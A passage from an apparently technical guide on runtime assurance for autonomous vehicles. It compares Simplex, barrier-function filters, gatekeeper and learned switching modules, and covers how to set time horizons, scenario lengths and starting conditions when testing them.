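Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for any verified controller. The module keeps a stored list of commands that it has already checked. At each step,

1. the untrusted controller proposes one command;
2. the backup controller adds further commands to make a complete plan;
3. the module checks that the vehicle stays safe if it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever;
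4. if the plan passes, it replaces the stored one, and otherwise the module keeps the old plan;
5. the vehicle carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

In the car-following run, the plan at 0.3 s is to accelerate for one step, brake for fourteen and then hold the speed. It passes with a smallest gap of 5.96 m. The plan at 0.4 s starts with another step of acceleration and fails, so the car brakes, as the 0.3 s plan commands next. It would also have braked if the backup controller had crashed or returned nonsense at 0.4 s.

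The safety proof is again an induction. The vehicle starts with a safe plan, and the module only replaces a plan with one that is safe forever. The proof needs only these two conditions, although Miller and colleagues list the method as safe only if all safe states are recoverable. A second theorem shows that the module never overrules the untrusted controller if every command from that controller leaves some safe plan available, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

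Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters that fly towards each other across a circle. The backup controller consisted of neural networks designed to advise one aircraft on how to avoid one other. When three aircraft used the networks alone, two of them passed within 175 ft of each other, under the 500 ft that counts as a near collision. With the module and a required distance of 1,500 ft, the closest approach was 1,602 ft. Four aircraft crossed safely either way, but they stayed 5,342 ft apart with the networks alone and came within 1,600 ft with the module, which made their detours much smaller. Fifteen aircraft circled as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed this, and their closest approach was 1,500.5 ft.

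A margin of half a foot is possible only because the module and the simulation used the same aircraft model. On a real aircraft, a stored plan can't correct for anything the model leaves out, such as a gust of wind, because it is a fixed list of commands. Mehmood and colleagues addressed this in a simpler test with seven robots by computing reachable sets for each plan. This took only about 2 ms, but the sets grew over time.

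### Correcting commands instead of switching

A control barrier function lets the module adjust a command where a switch would discard it. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then passes on the command closest to the untrusted controller's that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. The closer the vehicle gets to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

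For the car-following example, a suitable function is the gap to spare, h = g − 5 − w²/8, where g is the gap and w the closing speed. If α(h) is k times h, the condition limits the test car's acceleration to

4(kh/w − 1)

whenever the car is closing on the leader. In the starting state, h is 5 m and w is 4 m/s. With k = 1 per second, the filter immediately cuts the acceleration from 4 to 1 m/s². With k = 2 the limit is 6 m/s², so the command passes unchanged. With k = 0.5 the car has to brake at 1.5 m/s² straight away. At the edge, where h is zero, the limit is −4 m/s² for any k, which is exactly full braking. The filter therefore intervenes earlier and more gently than a switch, and the designer decides how early. A tester who compares a filter with a switch should report k, because it can change how much the filter appears to interfere.

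The difficulty is finding h. The obvious choice, h = g − 5, doesn't work because the gap shrinks at the closing speed, which doesn't depend on the car's acceleration at that moment, so the condition doesn't restrict the command. Llanes, Abate and Coogan describe a harder case in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*. A hovering drone can't accelerate sideways until it has tilted, so near level flight its thrust has no sideways effect and the standard remedies fail.

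The filter simulates a backup controller and requires the drone to remain able to reach a small region known to be safe. It checks this with reachable sets, which account for disturbances. An optimisation changes the untrusted command just enough to keep that region within reach, so the backup controller may never fly the drone. If the optimisation has no solution, the backup controller takes over. In a flight test, an unsafe controller sent two real drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart. The calculation took under 6 ms per cycle on a small onboard computer.

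*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* identifies weaknesses in both filters and Simplex designs. Filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle is moving, and their commands can chatter (alternate rapidly). Simplex designs avoid the optimisation, but they can let the untrusted controller operate only within the safe controller's certified region.

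### gatekeeper

Model predictive shielding always assumes that the safe controller takes over after one step. A method called gatekeeper also considers later handovers. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) sets out its theory. Gatekeeper builds candidate trajectories that follow the untrusted controller's plan up to some switching time and then follow the safe controller. A candidate is valid if it avoids the unsafe set throughout and, within the backup horizon (the time allowed for recovery), brings the vehicle into a state that the safe controller can hold. Gatekeeper normally commits to the valid candidate with the latest switching time. If there isn't one, it keeps the candidate it committed to earlier.

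The check covers a limited time but guarantees safety forever, because every valid candidate ends in a state from which the safe controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. As with Black-box Simplex, the vehicle needs a valid candidate at the start. The search takes little computation because it only has to find one number, the switching time. In a formation-flight problem with many obstacles, Agrawal and Panagou found near-optimal trajectories in about 1% of the time a general optimisation program took.

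gatekeeper solves the three-state system in which the recoverable set was too strict. From start, two steps of the untrusted controller lead to edge and back, and the safe controller can then stay at start. This candidate is valid, so the untrusted controller may drive. Model predictive shielding checks only a handover at edge, which ends in a crash, and therefore never lets it move.

### A direct comparison

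*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with model predictive shielding and a barrier filter that uses a simulated backup manoeuvre, with the same safe controller for all three. It compares the states in which each method leaves the untrusted controller's command unchanged.

Gatekeeper accepts the command in every state where shielding does, because a handover after one step is among the candidates that gatekeeper tries. The result for the barrier filter is slightly weaker. If the filter leaves the command unchanged in a state and in all nearby states of its safe region, the untrusted controller can drive for at least a moment without leaving that region, so gatekeeper accepts the command too. This may not hold at the boundary of the filter's inactive region.

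Kim and colleagues illustrated the difference with a simple simulated vehicle that had to pass a round obstacle. The untrusted controller steered toward a line on one side of the obstacle, and the safe controller steered toward a line on the other. gatekeeper accepted the untrusted controller from visibly more starting positions, including many from which an immediate switch to the other side would have failed.

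They then ran two fuller tests. In the first, called reach-avoid, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor to a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The safe controller drove to a pocket in the side wall and waited there. In the second, a car with realistic tire forces drove at 10 m/s in a clear lane of a five-lane highway. The safe controller changed to an empty lane further over, but a moving vehicle was in the lane between. The figures are averages of five trials with random initial conditions for the robot or car.

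| Test | Method | Steps with the untrusted controller's command unchanged | Goal reached | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | Barrier filter | 28.8% | No | 10.33 |
| Reach-avoid | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 |
| Reach-avoid | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 |
| Highway | Barrier filter | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 |
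| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 |

When Kim and colleagues evaluated gatekeeper's candidates in parallel, its computing time fell to 1.30 ms in the corridor and 2.97 ms on the highway, and the driving did not change.

In the corridor, the barrier filter and shielding sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed once and then continued. Because the safe controller could also stay in the goal area, a plan to drive on for several seconds and stop there could be valid even if a retreat from halfway would not have been. On the highway, going straight was always safe. The barrier filter and shielding still started a lane change because they checked whether one begun almost immediately would work, and the vehicle in between was about to block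 it.

Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup", and their explanation of it is convincing. The percentages are much weaker evidence about driving in general. Five trials is a small sample, and in both tests the safe controller's manoeuvre is temporarily blocked, the situation that favours gatekeeper most. Panagou also helped develop gatekeeper. On the highway, the untrusted controller never needed overriding, so that test measures needless interventions and not the ability to prevent a crash. Gatekeeper accepts more in any single state, but this doesn't guarantee a higher percentage over a whole run, because different decisions take the vehicle to different states.

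With this extra freedom, the robot may have no retreat halfway to the goal, so its safety depends on the prediction of the obstacle for the rest of the trip. If the obstacle came back early, switching immediately to the safe controller might not help. A tester should therefore include obstacles that change behaviour just after the module has committed to a long plan. The module also needs the untrusted controller's plan several seconds ahead, which is harder to get from a controller that can produce different outputs for the same input.

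gatekeeper still depends on a good safe controller and an accurate model, as the other two methods do. If it searches only a short time ahead or tries few switching times, Kim and colleagues note, it behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

### Learning when to switch

All these modules follow rules that people wrote. Miller and colleagues trained a module by reinforcement learning to use the untrusted controller as much as possible without ever entering the unsafe set. The module earns a reward at each step, for example 1 if the untrusted controller drives and 0 if the safe one does. A reward n steps in the future counts γⁿ times as much as one now, where γ is a number slightly below 1. In every unsafe state, the module receives this penalty instead of a reward:

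p = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest reward available in one step and n is the number of states in the system.

The penalty is large enough to outweigh anything the module could gain by being unsafe. If the module has no memory and the system no randomness, an unsafe run must reach the unsafe set before it repeats a state, so in fewer than n steps. Even after discounting, the penalty is then greater than r_max/(1 − γ), the most an endless run could earn in ordinary rewards. Every unsafe run therefore has a negative total, while a safe run can't, because the ordinary rewards are never negative. If the best total is zero or more, the module that achieves it is safe, and no other safe module earns more. If the best total is negative, no safe module exists for that starting state.

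In the three-state system where the recoverable set was too strict, the optimal module would let the untrusted controller drive all the time. The theorem also extends to systems with randomness, but the penalty must then be divided by the probability of the least likely n-step path, which can make the penalty very large.

The theorem requires a finite number of states and training that has found the optimal module, and both conditions are hard to meet in practice. With Miller and colleagues' value of γ = 0.995, a system with a million states would need a penalty of about 10²¹⁷⁹, far beyond the range of ordinary computer arithmetic. They replaced the number of states, n, with the number of steps in a training run, which was 150 for car following. With a maximum reward of 1, the penalty is then a manageable −424 or so, but training gives no information about a violation that would come at step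 151.

Training a neural network doesn't guarantee an optimal result either. Miller and colleagues tested the module after each round of training and kept the best performer among the versions that were safe in the tests. In one scenario they had to double the size of the network's layers to get a safe version. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, the kind used here. The case for the trained module's safety therefore rests on tests, as it does for the untrusted controller, and a tester should search for the module's failures just as hard as for the controller's.

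A learned module also depends on the untrusted controller it was trained with. It can permit a risky-looking manoeuvre because that controller always completed it in training. After a software update, the controller may no longer complete the manoeuvre, so the module needs retraining and retesting, whereas the induction proof for the recoverable set still holds.

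## Setting the time horizons

The time horizon in an RTAEval scenario sets only when a run stops. The simulator and the decision module add three more durations, and papers often call several of them "the horizon". In one highway test by Kim and colleagues, the system checked for danger every 0.05 s, searched up to 6 s ahead for a time to hand over, and allowed 3 s for the backup manoeuvre. To compare two designs "with a 3 s horizon", a tester needs to know which duration each figure refers to.

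| Duration | What it determines | If too short | If too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation step | Time between two recorded states | Runs take longer to compute | The vehicle can jump over an obstacle, and distances come out wrong |
| Look-ahead horizon | How far the decision module predicts before it approves a command | Takeovers come too late | Takeovers come needlessly early |
| Backup horizon | Time allowed for the safe controller to reach a state it can hold | The module misjudges which states are recoverable | Predictions of other traffic become too vague |
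| Scenario length | When the test run stops | Later failures go unrecorded | Quiet driving swamps the few seconds that matter |

### The simulation step

Miller and colleagues ran their own experiments with a step of 0.05 s, half the step in the car-following example. The step size can change whether a car is judged safe. Suppose the test car is 30 m behind the leader and closing at 14 m/s when it starts to brake fully. With continuous motion, the gap shrinks to 5.5 m, which is safe. The example's update rule overstates the distance covered while braking, so with 0.1 s steps the gap shrinks to 4.8 m, which is unsafe. With 0.05 s steps it shrinks to 5.15 m, which is safe. While the car accelerates, the same rule understates the distance it travels. A tester can halve the step until the results stop changing, or use the exact equations for constant acceleration. The remaining calculations in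 this section use exact motion.

A simulator with a coarse time step can also miss a collision completely. Simulation programmers call this tunneling, and *Efficient n-to-n Collision Detection for Space Debris using 4D AABB Trees* (2019) warns of it for simulations that check positions only at fixed times. A car at 24 m/s moves 2.4 m in 0.1 s. If the simulator treats the car as a point, a barrier 0.3 m thick falls between successive positions in seven-eighths of possible alignments, and the simulator records no contact. Modeling the car's full length solves this case, but the simulator can still miss two cars clipping corners between steps.

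Smaller steps reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Continuous Collision Detection for a Robotic Arm* (2019) compared two methods on 1,000 random straight paths, one that tests the whole movement and one that samples it. Sampling missed collisions even at a step of 0.001 s. A simple remedy for a car simulator is to draw a line from each position to the next, measured relative to the obstacle, and test whether the line crosses the obstacle. Alternatively, the tester can enlarge the obstacle by half the distance travelled per step, 1.2 m in this case. This catches every crossing but also counts some near misses as collisions.

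The simulation step should not determine how often the decision module runs. If the module runs at every step, cutting the step from 0.1 s to 0.01 s gives it ten times as many chances to intervene, perhaps far more than it would have on the vehicle.

### The look-ahead horizon

Suppose the gap is 14 m and the test car is closing at 8 m/s. Full braking would leave 6 m, so the state is recoverable. A module that looks ahead 0.5 s simulates the untrusted controller, which accelerates because the gap is over 10 m. The predicted gap falls to 9.5 m, well outside the unsafe set, so the module approves the command. One step later the gap is 13.18 m and the closing speed is 8.4 m/s. Full braking now takes 8.82 m, so the gap will shrink to 4.36 m or less whatever the module does.

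A look-ahead of 1.1 s prevents this mistake, because it extends to a predicted gap of 4.2 m. But it fails at higher speeds.

| Gap and closing speed | Look-ahead | Smallest predicted gap | Decision | Gap after one more step and full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m, 8 m/s | 0.5 s | 9.5 m | Approve | 4.36 m |
| 14 m, 8 m/s | 1.1 s | 4.2 m | Reject | – |
| 30 m, 14 m/s | 1.1 s | 12.2 m | Approve | 2.66 m |

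A look-ahead of 1.5 s would catch the last case too but, as the three-state example showed, no fixed look-ahead works for every system.

A short look-ahead is enough if the module compares its predictions with the recoverable set instead of the unsafe set, provided that the look-ahead covers the delay before the safe controller acts. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), the module makes a decision every Δ and looks 2Δ ahead, allowing for any command from the untrusted controller. It looks that far because the next decision may be Δ away, and the safe controller, which also runs at least once every Δ, may need up to another Δ to issue its first command.

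In the car-following example, this gives the same condition as NASA's checking interval τ, with 2Δ in place of τ. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the gap needed rises from 13 m to 16.4 m with Δ = 0.1 s and to 33 m with Δ = 0.5 s. Desai and colleagues warn about such early takeovers, and also that the two controllers may keep alternating if Δ is small and the rule for returning control is lenient.

In their drone tests, the delay was sometimes longer than assumed. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controllers prevented 109 potential failures by taking control, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the module had switched correctly but the computer ran the safe controller too late. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes. Many simulators can't reveal such a fault because simulated time stops while the software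 computes. In one of Miller and colleagues' scenarios with ten aircraft, the module based on reachable sets took 114 ms per decision on average, more than twice the 50 ms step, and the simulation paused until each decision was ready.

Errors in the vehicle model also call for a longer look-ahead. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, predicting a single step of 0.05 s was enough to keep the delivery robot within 1 m of its path when its motion was idealised, but not in a more realistic simulator or on the physical robot. The ranges below cover the different backups and test settings.

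| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, realistic simulator (m) | Largest deviation, physical robot (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1.8 to 3.3 | 5.4 to 11.4 |
| 0.25 s | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| 0.5 s | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| 0.75 s | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

The longer prediction makes the module react earlier, which provides a safety margin for everything the model leaves out. But the researchers found the necessary length by trial and error, and there is no proof that it is sufficient. A different surface or a heavier load might require a different length.

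### The backup horizon

For a safe controller that brakes, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) requires a horizon longer than the time the vehicle needs to stop under maximum braking. The vehicle must also end in a state that it can hold indefinitely. Both requirements are needed because they prevent different failures.

The state that the 0.5 s look-ahead accepted had a gap of 13.18 m and a closing speed of 8.4 m/s. A module that simulates only one second of full braking from that state predicts a gap of 6.78 m and detects no violation. But the car is still closing at 4.4 m/s, and it enters the unsafe set about half a second later. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same problem in path planning, where a plan can satisfy every constraint and still end at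 high speed just short of an obstacle beyond the horizon.

The module can rule this out by requiring a final state with no closing speed, as model predictive shielding does. If it keeps the one-second horizon, however, it becomes too cautious. The brakes can reduce the closing speed by only 4 m/s in one second, so the module would reject an approach at 5 m/s even with the leader 200 m ahead. The horizon has to cover the longest recovery in the scenario. Braking from a closing speed of 14 m/s takes 3.5 s, or 3.7 s with a brake delay of 0.2 s.

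The vehicle must be able to hold the final state because, as in Black-box Simplex, the module may have to follow an old plan to its end. If the plan ends with the car stopped, the module can keep extending it by leaving the car where it is, but it can't do this if the car is still moving towards something.

Park and colleagues applied this to simulated cars at an intersection without traffic lights. The cars drove at up to 10 m/s and braked at no more than 1.5 m/s², so stopping could take 6.67 s. The horizon was 67 steps, which is just long enough if each step lasts 0.1 s, as in their other experiment. A learned controller caused collisions in 4 of 100 test cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. The safety filter prevented all of these collisions. It intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases, of which at least 4, 9 and 23 would have had no collision without it.

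The states in which a vehicle can safely remain depend on what other road users may do. In the car-following example, matching the leader's speed is enough because the leader never brakes. If the leader might brake to a standstill, a cautious tester would require the test car to stop too. Stopping from 24 m/s takes 6 s, whereas matching speeds takes only 1 s. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by a large language model, computes fail-safe manoeuvres that end in states that remain safe forever, provided other road users behave as the assumed traffic rules and models allow.

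*Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that a module that has information only about the currently perceived surroundings generally can't certify safety forever without strong assumptions about what comes next, so its method certifies safety for a limited period. A test of such a design should include an obstacle that becomes visible just after the module has approved a plan, such as a stationary car around a bend.

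### How long horizons cause needless takeovers

A reachable set grows quickly with time. If the test car may apply any command up to full acceleration, the gap can shrink by an extra 2t² metres in t seconds, which is 0.5 m after half a second, 2 m after one second and 18 m after three. Suppose the car is following 10 m behind the leader at the same speed, which is the untrusted controller's target. After 1.6 s of full acceleration, it would be in the unsafe set. A module that checks every possible command over 2 s would therefore take control, although the gap isn't shrinking and the safe controller would have ample time to respond later.

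Uncertainty about other road users adds to this. Sudha, Hatledal and Coates (2026), in *ColNav*, a method for checking robot paths, assume that the other vehicle keeps a constant but imperfectly known speed and heading. The possible error in its predicted position after t seconds is then

along its path: e₁ + δ_s t + s t (1 − cos δ_ψ)

across its path: e₂ + (s + δ_s) t sin δ_ψ

where s is the estimated speed, δ_s and δ_ψ are the largest errors in speed and heading, and e₁ and e₂ are the position errors at the start. Take a car in the next lane at 20 m/s, with errors of 1 m/s, 3° and 0.5 m. The sideways error is 1.6 m after one second and 3.8 m after three. Two ordinary cars side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide have only 1.6 m between them, so a look-ahead of more than a second would predict a possible collision with a car that is simply staying in its lane.

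Sudha and colleagues also offer a version for normally distributed errors that allows for random changes in speed and direction. The spread due to those changes grows as t^1.5, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by about 2.8. The probabilities in this version apply to each moment separately, so the chance that the other vehicle stays inside the predicted region for the whole horizon is lower than the stated probability.

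Testers can limit the growth of the reachable sets by assuming that other drivers obey traffic law, but, as with RSS, this guarantees only that the car won't be at fault. They can also shorten the horizon, which *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) considers theoretically unsatisfactory. It argues that avoiding every reachable state is usually too cautious, because the vehicle will have more information later and can respond to what happens. But if the vehicle loses its sensors just after making a plan, it can no longer respond, so the plan is safe only if it avoids all the reachable sets known at that point. A tester who shortens the horizon for this reason should include a run in which the sensors fail.

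The time horizon also depends on how comfortable the backup manoeuvre is. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) sets the prediction horizon to the time needed to reach a safe state. A gentler manoeuvre takes longer, so the predicted regions for other vehicles grow and the car becomes over-cautious. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 5 s at 4 m/s² and 10 s at 2 m/s². In a design like gatekeeper, the look-ahead and the backup horizon add up. Kim and colleagues searched up to 10 s ahead in their corridor test and allowed 12 s for the backup, so the module could need the obstacle's position 22 s in advance. Predicting that far ahead is reasonable for an obstacle that crosses a corridor at constant speed, but hardly for a cyclist.

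Experiments with learned safety filters support the same conclusion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps for simulated robots under random disturbances. All four improved robustness, and 25 steps gave the most consistent results. With the 1-step horizon, more runs failed under strong disturbances, while the 50-step horizon sometimes made the robots too cautious to do the task well.

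### Tsai and Hariri's horizon experiment

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated highway car a mission to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and reach its goal within a fuel budget. The car also had driving limits, which were a minimum distance, a minimum time to collision and a minimum margin to the edge of the road. Their decision module simulates the planner's command for a number of steps. If any predicted state breaks a driving limit or makes the mission impossible, the module rejects the command, and a fallback controller keeps to the lane and slows down.

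They then made the planner faulty, so that it skipped checkpoints, entered restricted regions or wasted its budget. They ran each method 108 times, using three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts. The planner completed 44% of its missions without runtime assurance and 73% with the new module, with 95% margins of 9 and 8 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A Simplex module that checked only driving safety also completed 44%. It had no information about checkpoints or fuel, so this comparison shows that checking the mission helps, but not how far ahead to check. In a smaller trial with a learned policy in place of the planner's rules, success rose from 28% to 75% over 36 runs each.

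Tsai and Hariri varied the look-ahead separately. They measured false rejections, the share of feasible commands that the module rejected, in runs without faults.

| Look-ahead (steps) | Mission success with faults | Fallbacks per run with faults | False rejections | Mission success without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 16.77 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 15.36 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 5.19 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
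| 6 | 0.73 | 5.52 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the improvement comes between two and four steps. If each row again represents 108 runs, the difference between 0.72 and 0.73 is a single run. With the short horizons, the vehicle triggered the fallback about three times as often and still completed fewer missions, which fits Tsai and Hariri's explanation that short horizons make it react too late. Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps as the best compromise. The paper gives the horizons in steps rather than seconds, so the number can't be transferred to another vehicle.

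The false rejection rate rises with the look-ahead up to six steps, as might be expected, but falls back to 0.02 at eight. The drop is probably due to how few runs there were, and the figures are too weak to support either the rise or the fall. Every success rate in the last column and every average number of fallbacks in these runs is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six runs per horizon. That would mean nine fallbacks in total at six steps and two at eight, and a single run with many fallbacks could account for the difference.

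With the module in place, 30 runs still failed, and the fallback had been activated in all 30. The car broke a driving limit in 24 runs and entered a restricted region in the other 6. Traffic was dense in 21 of the 30. Tsai and Hariri attribute most of these failures to a weak fallback rather than poor detection, although they count 9 in which the mission problem was detected late or not at all.

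The counts don't show whether the fallback started too late or was too weak, because either can make a run fail. The module simulates the planner's command but never the fallback, so it can approve a command after which the fallback can no longer prevent a failure, as happened with the 0.5 s look-ahead at a gap of 14 m. A tester can separate the two causes by replaying each failed run and starting the fallback progressively earlier. If an earlier start prevents the failure, the module acted too late; otherwise, the fallback is too weak.

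### Choosing the scenario length

Miller and colleagues ran their car-following scenario for 10 s, the two-dimensional aircraft scenario for 20 s and the ground-collision scenario for 40 s. Their sample code stops after 5 s. To see what can be missed with such limits, suppose the test car starts 40 m behind the leader at the same speed, and its decision module uses the recoverable set to decide when to switch controllers.

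| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 23.2 | The safe controller takes over at a closing speed of 11.6 m/s |
| 4.5 | 9.5 | The untrusted controller, which now brakes as well, has control again |
| 6.0 | 5.04 | The gap is at its smallest |
| 7.6 | 10.2 | The car has dropped back, and the untrusted controller accelerates |
| 10.8 | 10.2 | The safe controller takes over again |

The untrusted controller repeats its mistake, and the safe controller has to step in every 6.4 s for as long as the run continues. A 10 s run would show only one takeover and an apparently clean return to normal driving. A 5 s run would end before the closest approach.

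A tester can build up the length in four parts:

1. **Conflict.** Run the untrusted controller alone from each planned start and note the latest time at which it first enters the unsafe set. In this example that is 4.3 s.
2. **Takeover and recovery.** Add the backup horizon for the highest closing speed in those runs. This is 15.6 m/s, which takes 3.9 s of braking plus 0.2 s for the brakes to respond.
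3. **Handing back control.** Add any waiting time that the module imposes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for instance, takes into account how long the safe controller has been active before it returns control. The car-following example has no such delay.
4. **A second conflict.** Add the time the untrusted controller needs to get into trouble again, which a trial run can show. Here it is 6.3 s.

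The total is 14.7 s, so 15 s would be a sensible length. The recovery time should come from the most realistic model available. With idealised motion, the delivery robot's longest recovery took 4.45 s. But on a tight circle, the physical robot took 12.7 s on average to recover with one of its backups and a 0.75 s look-ahead.

Much longer runs are seldom the best use of computing time. Desai and colleagues reported 34 crashes from a timing fault, compared with 109 successful takeovers. The fault was common relative to takeovers, even though it caused only one crash every three hours of flight. A few dozen short runs that each forced a takeover would probably have revealed it.

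Slow failures are an exception. With the faulty speedometer described earlier, the car took 13 s to enter the unsafe set. With a quarter of that error, it would take about 50 s, and no practical run length would catch every slow failure. So if the gap is still shrinking when a run ends, the result is undecided, and the tester should extend the run before counting it as a pass.

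## Choosing starting conditions and searching for failures

A run of the car-following example that starts with a gap of 4 m has failed before either controller acts. A run that starts with a gap of 12 m and the test car closing at 8 m/s has not yet failed, but the gap will shrink to 3.6 m even with full braking from the first step. Neither failure is evidence against the decision module, because no module could have prevented it.

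A start therefore has to pass two checks. It must lie outside the unsafe set and, if a failure is to count against the decision module, it must also lie in the recoverable set. From the recoverable set worked out earlier for the example's 0.1 s steps, a car closing at w m/s passes both checks if

starting gap > 5 + w²/8 + w/20

The second check depends on the choice of safe controller, so a starting condition from which full braking can't keep the vehicle safe may still be a fair test of a planner that can change lanes.

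It's best to have the program run these checks, because a bad start can be hard to spot in the code. The RTAEval sample that Miller and colleagues published places the follower at position 0 and the leader at 5, then creates an unsafe ball with the numbers 5 and 7. A comment describes the ball as centred on the leader, which would put the follower inside it at the start, whichever number is the radius. But the printed code omits the function that builds the ball. If that function uses 5 as an offset from the leader and 7 as the radius, the ball covers positions 3 to 17 and the follower starts outside it. One line of code comparing the first state with the unsafe set would show whether the follower starts inside.

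Starting conditions include the controller's internal state as well as positions and speeds. Black-box Simplex and gatekeeper need a stored safe plan at time zero, and a controller with memory may behave oddly until it has some history. A few seconds of ordinary driving before the hazard appears can provide both the plan and the history.

### From a description to a single run

Testers usually start by describing a situation in words and end with numbers that a simulator can run. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of detail, which it traces to the PEGASUS research project. These levels describe the traffic situation, which is only part of a scenario as RTAEval defines it.

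| Level | What it contains | Car-following example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | A car catches up with a slower one |
| Abstract | The same description as formal conditions | Same lane, test car behind, test car faster |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | Gap of 4 to 24 m, closing speed of 0 to 12 m/s |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Gap of 12 m, closing speed of 4 m/s |

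Special-purpose languages make these steps repeatable. Scenic draws scenes from probability distributions that the tester specifies, and its "require" statement sets a condition that every scene must meet. Saha and colleagues use a "require" statement to make another car start more than 10 m and at most 16 m from the test car. The recoverable-set check could also be written as a "require" statement.

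OpenSCENARIO DSL describes scenarios at the abstract level. In Bartocci and colleagues' example of overtaking, one car starts 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, moves to the lane on its left, and ends up 5 to 10 m ahead in the original lane. The specification leaves open how the car steers and how fast it goes. ROADLOGIC, their open-source tool, chooses these details. A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that meets the conditions, a motion planner turns it into trajectories, and a monitor checks that the finished simulation matches the specification. However, all vehicles start from a standstill, so a tester who wants a run to begin at 24 m/s would have to adapt the tool or cut off the beginning of the simulation.

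Neither a range nor a hard limit specifies how often each value occurs on the road. Ten runs with gaps spread evenly between 10 and 20 m show what happens at those gaps, but the share that fail is not a failure rate for real traffic.

### A grid for the car-following example

The simplest way to choose starting conditions from their ranges is to use a grid. In the table below, the untrusted controller drives alone from 24 starting conditions, and each run lasts until the car's first closest approach to the leader.

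| Starting gap | Closing at 0 m/s | Closing at 4 m/s | Closing at 8 m/s | Closing at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| 8 m | Safe | Safe | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| 12 m | Safe | **Fails** | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| 16 m | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** | Unavoidable |
| 20 m | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** | Unavoidable |
| 24 m | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** | **Fails** |

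A start is "invalid" if the car is already in the unsafe set, and "unavoidable" if full braking from the first step can't keep the car out of it. These make up 10 of the 24 starts, so if the tester left them in, even a perfect decision module would appear to fail in 42% of runs. The tester can use the three safe cells only to check that a module doesn't interfere needlessly.

The other 11 starts are the useful ones for testing whether a module takes over in time. A module that simulates the untrusted controller one second ahead lets the car into the unsafe set from all 11. The rule based on the recoverable set keeps the car out every time. From a gap of 16 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s, the one-second module takes over early enough, at 0.7 s, but hands control back one step later, and the gap eventually falls to 3.6 m.

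The failures lie at the larger gaps because the untrusted controller has more room to build up speed. A tester who assumed that small gaps are the most dangerous and tried only those would find mostly unavoidable crashes. The start at 8 m and 4 m/s counts as safe only because the run stops at the first closest approach. In a longer run without a module, the car swings back and enters the unsafe set on its second approach, at about 7 s.

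A coarse grid can miss a narrow band of failures, so it makes sense to add starting conditions wherever neighbouring cells have different outcomes. The larger problem is the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, two parameters require 100 runs and six require a million.

### Other ways to pick starts

Some of the alternatives estimate how often failures happen, and others only find failures.

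| Method | Does it estimate how often failures happen? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | No, only the share of the grid that fails | The number of runs explodes with more parameters |
| Random draws from traffic data | Yes, if the data and traffic model are representative | Almost every run is uneventful |
| Crash reconstructions | No | They cover only crashes that human drivers had |
| Search for the smallest margin | No | It can keep finding the same failure |
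| Adaptive stress testing | No, but it looks for the likeliest failure | It needs a probability for every disturbance |
| Language models | No | They favour certain patterns and can ignore limits |
| Importance sampling | Yes, under the same conditions as random draws | One failure in a rarely drawn situation can upset the estimate |

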